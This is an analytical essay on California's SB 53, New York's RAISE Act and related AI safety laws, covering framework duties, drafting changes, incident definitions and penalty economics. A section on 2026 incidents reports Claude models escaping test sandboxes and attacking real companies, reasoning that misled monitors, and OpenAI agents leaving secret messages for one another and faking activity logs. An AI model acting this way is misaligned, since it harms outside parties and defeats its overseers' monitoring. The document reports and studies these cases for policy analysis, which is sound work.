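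The words "comply with" give the framework its legal force. A company that broke its own safety policy used to risk mainly its reputation, but now the attorney general can seek a civil penalty. However, the company chooses the wording, and it is hard to prove a breach of a vague promise. In February 2026, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that it was in compliance and that the relevant wording in its framework was ambiguous, according to Fortune (2026). Requiring companies to follow their own plans may encourage them to write vaguer ones, since they could be sued for breaking any specific promise.

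The developer can also change its framework. It must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material modification, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. No official has to approve the change, and SB 53 sets no test for an adequate justification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticised this freedom. The group wanted any federal law to let agencies set formal standards and hold companies to them.

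The rest of the section is mostly about disclosure. Any frontier developer must publish basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, by the time it releases a new frontier model. A large developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. All of this can go in a system card, which many companies already publish with a new model.

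Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn that companies have a reason to assess less if assessments trigger reports and the law sets no minimum for them. SB 53 reduces this problem somewhat because it requires developers to describe in their framework how they assess risk from internal use, and to follow that framework.

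Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This rule covers statements made anywhere, including in company policies outside the statutory framework.

Section 22757.12 does not forbid releasing a dangerous model. The developer in the virus example could lawfully release its model under SB 53 if its framework allowed the release and its published summary was honest. The California Legislature acknowledged this limit in its findings, which state an intent "to create more transparency" and add that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care.

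### Applying the baseline test

It is best to compare each clause with each company's existing practices separately, because a law may add new duties only in some clauses and only for some companies. Evidence from before the bill is the most useful, since companies may change their practices when they expect a law.

The duty to publish a framework requires little new from the leading companies. The California Legislature wrote in finding (l) of SB 53 that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the creation, use and publication of frameworks as best practice. Anthropic said in its endorsement that the bill's requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. Anthropic published its first safety policy in September 2023, two years before SB 53 passed.

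Other clauses do better:

| Duty in SB 53 | Practice before the law | What the law adds for a leading company |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Leading companies already did | Little, unless they would later have stopped |
| Comply with the framework | Companies followed it at their own discretion | A legal penalty for breaking it |
| Publish risk summaries for new models | Anthropic and several rivals published similar documents | Little, unless they would later have stopped |
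| Send the state summaries of internal-use risk | No state channel existed | Regular information for the government |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | No such state duty existed | A new duty, though a narrow one |

Anthropic's description understates what the bill requires. Its own list of the requirements included confidential reports to the state, which no company could already have been filing because the receiving office had no system for accepting them.

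Defenders of SB 53 have two replies to the charge that it is redundant. One is that the law applies to companies that do less than the leaders. Finding (l) also states that not all developers' reporting is consistent and sufficient, and there is good evidence for this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

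Those criteria are demanding, and the scores measure documents, which may differ from what companies do in practice. Still, the scores suggest how far a framework can fall short of established risk management. SB 53 would require a large developer with no framework to publish one and follow it. That would be a real change for the developer, but the law would not require it to match Anthropic's standards or the higher standards of an airline.

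The other reply is that a legal duty stops companies from backsliding. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development at certain danger points, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

It is less clear how much SB 53 limits backsliding. When Anthropic published its framework under the law in December 2025, it said the law ensured that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". The word "quietly" matters because SB 53 allows a company to abandon a commitment openly.

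### Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026

On 24 February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and openly abandoned a prominent commitment. The company had earlier described the RSP as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety measures kept the risk acceptable, but the new version dropped that language. According to Firstpost, Anthropic said it would "no longer abide by" its commitment to pause, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

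When it announced the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave as further reasons that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that some planned safeguards might be impossible for one company alone. It kept its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse and promised to publish a risk report every three to six months.

The old promise was also weaker than many people thought. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund point to a footnote that allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors were not meeting similar standards. In the first version, this exception applied only in an "extreme emergency", but the company broadened it in the second. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, but they believe dropping the commitment makes the company more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks.

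SB 53 would not have prevented the change, because Anthropic had published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, as its framework under the law. It described the RSP as a voluntary policy that could go beyond legal requirements or differ from them. The attorney general can penalise a breach of the compliance framework, but not of a promise that appears only in the RSP. Any large developer can divide its commitments this way, keeping the ambitious ones in a document that the state cannot enforce.

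The outcome would have been the same if the promise had been in the compliance framework. SB 53 would have required Anthropic to publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days, and Anthropic published the new RSP and its reasons on the same day. The law would have mattered only if the company had broken the promise before changing the text. Frequent revision makes that mistake easier to avoid, and Anthropic lists four versions of the RSP between 24 February and 26 May 2026.

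SB 53's rule against misleading statements could have given a company a reason to withdraw a public promise to pause. If the company had privately decided never to honour the promise, keeping it public might have misled people about how the company manages catastrophic risk. Withdrawing it would improve honesty but not necessarily safety. Williams and Freund make a similar trade-off when they conclude that candour about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow.

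Anthropic could also have rewritten its policy under stricter duties, but the change would have mattered less. SB 1047 or the original RAISE Act would have barred the company from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, regardless of its policy. A signatory of the EU Code must likewise still judge whether risks are acceptable before it proceeds, although it has considerable freedom to define what is acceptable.

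### How definitions decide which events count

A duty applies only to the events and models that fit its definitions. SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a *critical safety incident* within 15 days of discovering it, and defines the term as any of four things:

- unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of a model's weights, if it results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
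- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

A foreign intelligence service could therefore steal the complete weights of a frontier model, and the developer would not have to report it as long as nobody was hurt. The injury conditions narrow the law a great deal, and legislators tightened the list late in the process, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). SB 53's whistleblower provisions use a slightly wider definition, which also counts weight theft that damages property, but that definition helps determine which employees the law protects and creates no duty to report.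 New York and Illinois use California's four categories, according to Arnold and Llerena.

Events in 2026 tested these definitions. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own records and found four incidents, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In each, an outside partner had built a hacking exercise in which Claude had to find hidden information. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

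| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository; 15 real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database | Repeatedly asserted in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, and continued |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise, and continued |
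| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after it could not abort its task | Anthropic has published only a preliminary assessment |

It is unclear whether SB 53 covered any of these models, since none of the three models that CSIS counted above the law's computing threshold in May 2026 was a Claude model. But Anthropic publishes a compliance framework for its frontier models, so it presumably accepts that the law covers at least some of them. The rest of this analysis assumes that the law covers all four.

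The weight-theft category does not fit because, although the models broke into other organisations' systems, nobody gained unauthorised access to Claude's weights. Anthropic also found no case in the first three incidents of a model copying itself out. There were no known injuries either.

A catastrophic risk did not materialise either. The attacks arguably fit one of the listed kinds of catastrophe, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. But the effects Anthropic described, such as access to a database with several hundred rows of data, were far below the mass casualties or $1 billion in damage that the definition requires.

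Whether this was a loss of control is more debatable, partly because SB 53 doesn't define the phrase. The models attacked organisations without authorisation for between 10 and 34 hours, and Anthropic learned of it only when it reviewed old records. But Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned task, and the internal research model stopped of its own accord. The reporting duty doesn't depend on the answer here, because nobody died or suffered bodily injury.

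The remaining category, deception, applies only if several conditions all hold. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence or evade oversight in any of the four cases. The Mythos 5 case comes closest to qualifying. The model registered its PyPI account through a disposable email service, but any deception there was aimed at PyPI, and the category covers only deception of the developer. More troublingly, when Anthropic later tested monitors that read a model's reasoning, they concluded from the Mythos 5 transcript that the environment was simulated. Analysis of the model's internal activity also weakly suggested that its stated beliefs might not match its internal state. A prosecutor could call this a deceptive technique, but that seems a stretch, because reasoning biased toward finishing a task can mislead a monitor without being a means of defeating it.

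The evaluation exception probably would not have excused Anthropic. The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself. The exercises at issue were designed to elicit hacking, so a model that deceived its developer during one could still trigger a report. Arnold and Llerena read the exception this way when they examined the Hugging Face breach. KQED described the exception more broadly than the text does, reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

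They thought materially increased catastrophic risk was the hardest condition to meet in that case, and it is hard to meet here too. Anthropic called the incidents more severe than anything it had previously reported. In a simulated replication, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. This is evidence of a dangerous tendency, but 15 infected systems are still far short of a billion-dollar attack.

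On the published facts, none of the four incidents was reportable under SB 53. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, also reported that the law did not cover the Anthropic cases. The conclusion is firm for the three categories that depend on harm but less firm for deception, because the finding that Claude concealed nothing comes from Anthropic, which would have had to report any deception. Anthropic has given the evaluator METR access to investigate independently, which could change the conclusion. A separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute is harder to judge. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and it took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

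OpenAI's case for not reporting looks weaker than Anthropic's. An official at the Office of Emergency Services told legislators on 10 August that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold". Later that month, METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that found OpenAI's agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs, as Mission Local reported. Faking logs is much closer to deceiving a developer's monitoring than anything Anthropic described. The breach might still not have met the increased-risk condition, but the official answered before important evidence was public.

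The definition often depends on facts a developer cannot know until someone has investigated, such as whether a model was deceptive or whether an event points to catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena object that incident reports are supposed to produce that information, so a law shouldn't require it before anyone files one. They propose that companies report unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or security failures, even when nobody has been harmed.

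The FRONTIER Act text from Rep. Trahan's office counts weight theft and loss of control as incidents even without any death or injury. All four Claude cases might qualify if loss of control includes a model attacking outsiders while it pursues an assigned task.

Stricter duties can miss the same events if their definitions exclude testing. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the OpenAI breach because it had several possible triggers. Its ban on risky use might not have applied, because it exempted training and "reasonable evaluation", and the breach happened during an evaluation. The original RAISE Act's ban applied only to deployment. Either bill would more likely have made a difference through audits or required safeguards.

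OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, including by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A monitoring rule with a defined minimum would have passed the baseline test for Anthropic early in 2026. Anthropic acknowledged in July that real-time monitoring of the evaluation logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The company has since introduced more thorough monitoring, so the same rule would now add less for Anthropic, mainly by making that monitoring harder to stop.

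## Comparing a law with its summaries and earlier drafts

Most people learn what an AI safety law does from a governor's announcement, a news story or a committee's analysis rather than from the statute itself. These accounts are sometimes based on an old draft or leave out an important clause. A reader can check them in an afternoon, because state legislatures publish their laws and earlier drafts, and California also publishes staff analyses of a bill at each stage.

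### A method anyone can repeat

1. Find the text in force. In California this is the "chaptered" version, the one the Secretary of State files as law. In New York, check whether legislators have amended the law since the governor signed it.
2. Mark the verbs, definitions, exceptions, enforcement clause and start date.
3. Match each public claim about the law to a clause. Note any claim that goes further than its clause, and any important clause that nobody mentions.
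4. Compare the final text with earlier versions, using the committee analysis as a guide. For each change, ask what a company may now do, or stop doing, that the earlier version would have prevented.

A law's verbs matter because legislators mix duties with permissions and suggestions. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services "shall" review incident reports from developers but only "may" review reports from the public. Reporting incidents that involve models below the computing threshold is "encouraged, but not required".

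Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services may also later let developers follow federal incident-reporting rules instead of California's. It can do this by designating a federal law or guidance document whose rules are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's.

The enforcement clause covers fewer companies than the duties do. Frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue have several duties, including reporting critical safety incidents, but the civil penalty in section 22757.15 applies only to large frontier developers. Senator Scott Wiener said in September 2025 that smaller companies would "still have a more limited obligation", according to CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). His statement is accurate, but those obligations fail the enforcement condition unless some other law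 provides a penalty.

A law's text may not state its start date. SB 53, for example, does not give one, because new California statutes ordinarily take effect on the following 1 January.

### SB 53 in four documents

Four documents give an official account of SB 53 as it stood in September 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection prepared an analysis for its hearing on 11 September. The Legislative Counsel, the legislature's lawyers, wrote a digest that appears at the top of the bill. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom issued a press release, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), when he signed the bill on 29 September. The fourth is the chaptered text, the version enacted into law.

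| Subject | Governor's release | Counsel's digest | Committee analysis | Chaptered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish it | Write, implement and publish it | Write, implement, comply with and publish it | Write, implement, comply with and publish it |
| Reports on new models | No mention | No mention | Required | Required |
| Critical safety incidents | A mechanism for reporting them | A mechanism for reporting them | Developers must report within 15 days | Developers must report within 15 days |
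| Civil penalty | Exists; no amount | Exists; no amount | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million per violation, for large frontier developers only |
| CalCompute, a public computing cluster | The law establishes a consortium to plan it | Only if the state provides money | Only if the state provides money | Only if the state provides money |

The governor's release and the digest both omit the duty to comply with the framework. That duty lets the attorney general penalise a company for breaking its own safety plan. Someone who read only the release would think a company just had to publish a plan. The digest does include "implement", but a company could argue that it had implemented a framework by setting up the teams and procedures, even if it later ignored one of its own rules. The chaptered text rules out that argument because it includes "comply with" among the duties and separately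 lists failure to comply with the framework in the penalty clause.

The digest's wording closely matches the July draft of the same duty, so its writers may have carried the sentence over. The digest also mistakenly refers to risks from "internet use" of models where the law concerns internal use. California courts sometimes consult a digest when a statute is ambiguous, but this part of SB 53 is clear.

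In other places, the governor's release makes SB 53 sound stronger than it is. According to the release, a company must describe how it "has incorporated" national and international standards. The law only requires it to describe how it "approaches" incorporating them, so a company that has adopted very few could still comply. The release also describes the law as protecting whistleblowers in general, but its new protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on existing California law.

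Journalists can also miss late amendments. On 13 September, Bloomberg Government's *AI Safety Disclosure Legislation Sent to California Governor* (2025) reported that SB 53 would protect "workers and contractors" who reported problems. Legislators had already removed contractors from the bill, so it does not protect an outside expert whom a company hires to attack its model in a test.

Even official analyses can describe provisions left over from earlier bills. The Assembly's floor analysis of the 2 September version of SB 53 began with a statement that the bill would make operators of computing clusters collect information about their customers. That provision came from SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed a year earlier, and it isn't in the analysis's own list of SB 53's provisions. The analysis also reproduces a letter in which the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, attacks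 a "$100,000,000 compute cost threshold", which also seems to come from SB 1047.

The Senate's final floor analysis has a similar problem. It quotes a statement from Wiener's office that developers would report incidents to the attorney general, who could also adjust which companies the bill covered. Amendments on 5 September had already moved the reports to the Office of Emergency Services and removed that power from the attorney general. The numbered list of provisions in the same analysis is correct about who receives the reports. The detailed list in a California analysis is safer to rely on than the opening summary or the author's statement, though none of them replaces the bill's text.

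### How much to read into "light-touch"

The committee's staff lowered their estimate of what SB 53 would do between their July and September 2025 analyses. They called the bill "light-touch" in July and "very light-touch" in September. The change in how they described the safety plans is more informative. In July, they wrote that the plans would ensure developers "maintain a baseline standard of safety practices". In September, they replaced "safety practices" with "transparency for their processes".

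Wiener also called the bill "very light touch" at the hearing, after the committee's vice chair, Diane Dixon, asked how legislators could know that they would not stifle innovation. He still thought the bill would have an impact. In a letter to legislators, which the Senate's analysis reproduces, sponsors of the bill had similarly described the requirements on large companies as "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing".

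This last remark bears directly on the baseline. It is striking coming from the bill's supporters, but they had a reason to make the bill sound easy, since they were trying to win votes from legislators who worried about burdening an industry. The staff's wording is better evidence because staff were advising members of both parties. "Very light-touch" seems a fair description of a law that sets no standard for the content of a safety plan, but it describes the duty to follow that plan less well.

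### What changed between July and September

LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists the dates of each amendment and vote. The Senate first passed the bill 37–0 on 28 May, but that vote doesn't show support for the law Newsom signed, because Wiener only added the transparency duties in July, after the governor's expert group had published its final report. The Senate passed the final version 29–8 in September.

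On 16 July the Assembly committee agreed to amendments that made the bill stronger. *SB 53*'s final version is weaker than that one in most respects, though not in all:

| Provision | Version agreed in July | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the safety plan | Must describe each topic "in specific detail" | Must describe how the developer "approaches" each topic |
| Duty to follow the plan | Must "implement" it | Must "implement" and "comply with" it |
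| Outside audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable in every case | Reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| A model first reaching the developer's own danger threshold | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Published | Confidential summaries sent to the state |
| Revenue at which the main duties begin | $100 million | $500 million |
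| Frontier developers with less revenue | No duties | Basic reports on new models and reports of incidents |

The September analysis lists 13 ways in which legislators had narrowed the bill, beginning with the loss of independent audits. The committee had added the audit clause in July, so it was in the bill for less than two months, and audits would not have started until 2030. The draft that Wiener brought to the committee in July had no audit clause, so the final law lost no audits compared with that draft. Someone who wants to show that a legislature gutted a bill will naturally pick its strongest draft for comparison, so it helps to check how long that draft lasted.

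Still, the clause would have addressed one of SB 53's main weaknesses. According to the committee's July analysis, an auditor would have had to report any part of a safety plan that was too unclear to show whether the company had complied. When a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, the company argued partly that its framework was ambiguous. From 2030, an auditor might have caught this kind of ambiguity before it led to a dispute.

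Another item on the committee's list is a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. This is correct but gives a misleading impression of the change. The July version had several levels of penalty:

| Type of violation | Maximum in July | Maximum in the final law |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, with no serious danger | $10,000, with 30 days to correct a first violation | $1 million |
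| Knowing but not dangerous, or dangerous but unknowing | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing and dangerous, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
| Knowing and dangerous, repeated | $10 million | $1 million |

The maximum penalty fell only for repeated, knowing violations that put people in serious danger. It stayed the same for a first such violation and rose tenfold or a hundredfold for lesser ones. The final law requires the amount to depend on the severity of the violation, so a court would presumably not impose $1 million for a late report. But the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups complained about this possibility and asked unsuccessfully for at least 60 days to correct violations. This comparison doesn't show how much any of these amounts would deter a large AI company.

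The committee's list also leaves out a significant change, which readers can find only by comparing the two texts. Under the July version, a developer would have had to tell the attorney general when one of its models first reached a danger threshold in the company's own safety plan. A company that found its new model could help a novice make a biological weapon would have had to report that within 15 days, even if nobody had used the model for harm. Staff mentioned in general terms that legislators had narrowed the categories of incident "to those that actually result in harm", but legislators had removed this category altogether.

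The duty to comply with the safety plan, by contrast, became stronger. In July, before the words "comply with" were in the bill, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said that developers would publish their protocols "and then they will have to follow them", according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). She may have thought that "implement" already meant this. By 2 September the bill explicitly required developers to comply. This change is easy to overlook because it came in the same few weeks as most of the weakening amendments, and a list of only those amendments would leave it out.

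### Who asked for the changes

Drafting histories can supply some of the evidence that most claims of regulatory capture lack, because they can link a request to a specific clause. The committee wrote that legislators had narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns". The Chamber of Commerce and its allies thanked Wiener for changing the level of detail required in safety plans, which fits the removal of the phrase "in specific detail". They still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further, and they did not get several other changes they wanted, including weaker rules on whistleblowers and more time to correct violations.

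Industry was not the only party negotiating over the bill. Adam Billen of Encode, a youth-led group that sponsored it, told the September hearing that the last amendments came out of negotiations with the governor's administration and other stakeholders. Newsom had vetoed the previous bill, so his staff had a great deal of influence whether or not companies were lobbying them. A reader can't tell from these documents which party insisted on a particular deletion.

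When the committee added a revenue threshold of $100 million in July, its staff noted that Anthropic had recently suggested that figure in its proposal for transparency rules. The threshold exempted small developers from the bill. Anthropic was too large to benefit from it, so the legislature seems more likely to have borrowed an idea than to have let a company write itself an exemption. The documents don't show who wanted to raise the figure to $500 million.

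The public reasons given for a change are worth checking in the same way as claims about the law. In his 2024 veto message, Newsom criticised SB 1047 for "focusing only on the most expensive and large-scale models". But SB 53, which he later signed, has much the same limitation, since it uses the same computing threshold and reserves its main duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. His complaint that SB 1047 imposed stringent standards even on basic uses better explains the difference between the two bills, because SB 53 has few standards of any kind.

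Newsom's office also described SB 53 as "responsive to" the report by his group of experts. This is largely true of transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. But the experts argued that independent assessment of risks was essential, and SB 53 only requires companies to disclose how far outside evaluators took part. The experts also cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size, but the final law relies heavily on them. The committee's statement that the bill incorporates "some of" the recommendations is more accurate.

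### Hochul signed one text and announced another

New York shows why the method begins with finding the text in force. The RAISE Act still contained its release ban when the legislature passed it in June 2025. MultiState explains that, by long-standing custom, New York legislators do not send a bill to the governor until the governor asks for it. For a controversial bill, the request may not come until the end of the year. The governor can use this time to negotiate "chapter amendments", changes that the legislature enacts in a separate bill after the governor signs the original.

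Governor Hochul opened negotiations with a proposal that copied California's SB 53 almost word for word, according to City & State (2025), a magazine that covers New York politics. The final agreement kept SB 53 as its base, with "just a handful of changes to strengthen it".

In December 2025 Hochul signed the original bill, but her announcement described the agreed version. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* warned clients that the enacted text did not yet include the agreed revisions, and relied on the governor's press release to explain what the law would require. Until Hochul signed the amendments in March 2026, the enacted text still had the release ban and the higher penalties, while almost everyone was discussing a version that the legislature had yet to pass.

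| Provision | Bill passed in June 2025 | Law after the March 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | No ban |
| Maximum penalty for a first violation | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum penalty for later violations | $30 million | Lower than before |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Oversight office | None | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
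| Power to make rules | None | Department of Financial Services may issue rules |

The amendments removed the only clause that could have stopped a company from releasing a model, and in exchange New York got a permanent office with the power to write rules. SB 53 creates no comparable office. In September 2025, California's legislators removed the attorney general's rulemaking power from the bill and left the Department of Technology to make annual recommendations, which the legislature may ignore.

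New York kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, but anyone comparing reporting deadlines should also check what starts the clock. California's committee described the original New York deadline as running from when a developer becomes aware of an incident. According to Hochul's announcement, as the New York Law Journal (2025) quotes it, the clock starts when a developer determines that an incident occurred. A company that spends a month deciding whether an event qualifies could be late under the first description and on time under the second.

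Reactions to the signing differed mainly because people compared the law with different alternatives. State Senator Andrew Gounardes, one of the sponsors, called it "an enormous win" in the New York State Senate's announcement, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, which added that technology lobbyists and investors had spent millions trying to block or weaken the bill. City & State described Hochul's proposed amendments as a complete rewrite. Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed the law's similarity to California's as a step toward less patchwork regulation. These statements are compatible because New York ended up with more regulation than it had before, less than its legislature had voted for, and about as much as companies already faced in California.

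The many versions of New York's RAISE bill also misled California's committee staff. Both committee analyses of SB 53 compared it with RAISE but linked to "print A", which came before "print B", the version Hochul signed. The July analysis praised New York for requiring independent audits and used this to argue for adding them to SB 53. It also credited the New York bill with whistleblower protections. New York's final law has neither, though the argument for audits may have been good anyway.

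### Mistakes to avoid when comparing texts

Carelessness or lack of space explains the errors in the press release better than spin does. Newsom's office summarized a 16-page law in five bullet points. Any selection would have drawn objections, and an omission alone doesn't make a short summary deceptive. The release also left out the duty to comply, which made SB 53 sound weaker in at least one important respect. A governor looking for credit would presumably have wanted to mention that duty, and spin would be a more reasonable suspicion if every error had made the law sound tougher than it was.

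Amendments that narrow a bill may also fix a flaw in it. The July version of SB 53 included the ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack" among its "dangerous capabilities". Nearly any model that writes code can assist in a cyberattack in some minor way, so this wording could have covered almost every model above the computing threshold. The final law instead counts cyberattacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight.

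That solved the drafting problem but may have created a worse one. If a criminal group used a frontier model to shut down a power grid, directing it at every step, the damage could far exceed $1 billion. But the attack probably would not fit the law's definition of a catastrophic risk, because humans were supervising the model. Legislators could instead have required that the model provide expert-level assistance, as they did in the same definition for chemical and biological weapons. Counting the change as simply one of 13 narrowings hides that it both fixed a drafting problem and weakened the law.

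Other amendments on the list look more like routine cleanup. One clarifies that a fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. Without it, a developer could arguably have caused a billion-dollar catastrophe by releasing a product that lowered its competitors' share prices. Another protects statements a company made reasonably and in good faith. This makes misleading statements about risk harder to punish, but it also makes it safer for companies to publish uncertain results, which is much of what SB 53 is for.

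Comparing a law with an earlier draft also assumes that the draft could have become law. SB 1047 was far stricter than SB 53, but Newsom vetoed it. If he would also have vetoed an SB 53 with audits, the public lost little when legislators dropped them, but nobody outside the negotiations knows whether he would have. It is still useful to know what legislators gave up, but a dropped clause is not by itself evidence that they could have kept it.

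Some laws also let an agency add requirements after they are signed. New York's Department of Financial Services could use its new power under RAISE to make large developers report in much more detail than the statute requires, or it could do very little. The New York Law Journal noted that the department's powers are narrower than the sponsors had hoped, so it probably can't restore the release ban by regulation. Anyone assessing RAISE should repeat the comparison whenever the department issues rules, and treat the final rules as part of the law's text.

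## How breaches are found and what they cost

A strict, clearly worded duty can still have no effect if a company loses nothing by ignoring it. The economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) gives the standard account of this problem, treating an offender as someone who weighs the gain from an offence against the likely penalty. This arguably describes large companies better than it describes most criminals, since companies employ people to make such estimates.

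### When a breach pays

Let B be the company's gain from breaking a rule, F the penalty, and p the probability that the state both finds the breach and makes the company pay. The company keeps the gain whatever happens afterwards, so on average the breach is worth

B − p × F

The breach pays if this amount is above zero, which means if B > p × F. The product p × F is the *expected penalty*. At the break-even probability, p*, the gain and the expected penalty are equal:

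B = p* × F, so p* = B / F

Suppose skipping a safety test saves a company $2 million and the penalty is $10 million. The break-even probability is then 20%, so the company would skip the test if it thought its chance of being punished was lower than that. If the penalty were only $1 million, the company would come out $1 million ahead even if the state caught it every time.

In Becker's model, a government can make up for a low chance of catching violators by setting a high penalty. Investigators cost money every year, while raising the penalty in a statute costs almost nothing. A legislature that caps the penalty at a low level gives up this option and has to rely on detection.

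The probability p is the chance that someone discovers the breach, an official decides to bring a case, and the case succeeds. If the chances of these three steps were 30%, 50% and 60%, p would be 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 9%. Doubling the chance of discovery would raise p only to 18%. These figures are made up, because the AI laws are too new for anyone to estimate real ones.

### How officials learn of a breach

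Some breaches are easy to find. Anyone can see when a large developer has released a frontier model without publishing a transparency report. It is much harder to find out that a company skipped a test it had promised in its safety framework, because the evidence is inside the company. The enacted laws differ a good deal in how they get this evidence out of the company.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) | EU AI Act |
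|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a determination or a reasonable belief | 72 hours after a reasonable belief | "Without undue delay" |
| Compulsory yearly audit | No | No | From 2028 | No, but the Commission can evaluate models |
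| Special whistleblower protection | Staff who handle incident risk | None | Staff who handle incident risk | Workers and contractors, under a general EU directive |
| Power in the law to demand information | None | Office can add reporting duties by rule | Redacted audit report on request | Documents, information and access to models |
| Fee on developers to pay for oversight | No | Yes | Yes | No |

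All four laws depend first on companies reporting their own incidents. New York's deadline is probably stricter than the governor's announcement suggested, because the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains two triggers. The 72 hours can start when the developer determines that an incident occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one did. The second trigger would catch a company that delayed its determination, though its lawyers could argue that the word "or" lets it count from either one. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) avoids that argument by using only reasonable belief.

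Who receives the report also matters, because in all three states only the attorney general can sue over an unreported incident or a breach of a framework. Only Illinois sends incident reports straight to the attorney general. California's Office of Emergency Services "may" pass a report to other state agencies, and New York's office must consider passing it to the attorney general but doesn't have to. A report that isn't passed on might improve public safety, but it does little to raise the probability of a penalty.

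Self-reporting is also weak when reporting an incident would reveal another breach. Suppose a report would show that the developer had broken its own framework, and the state always seeks the maximum penalty. Under SB 53, a developer that files the report pays $1 million for breaking the framework. If it doesn't file, it pays nothing unless the state finds out, in which case it pays $2 million because the missing report is a second violation. Silence therefore costs less on average if the chance of discovery is below one half. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for a later violation, so the total there could reach $4 million, and silence would cost less only if the chance of discovery were below one quarter. That assumes a court would treat the missing report as a later violation, even though the two violations happened around the same time.

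Outsiders can't easily notice a missing incident report, because all three states exempt the reports from their public-records laws. The public will get anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a report might describe a security hole the company hasn't fixed. But journalists and rival companies, who often expose wrongdoing in other industries, will find it hard to do so here.

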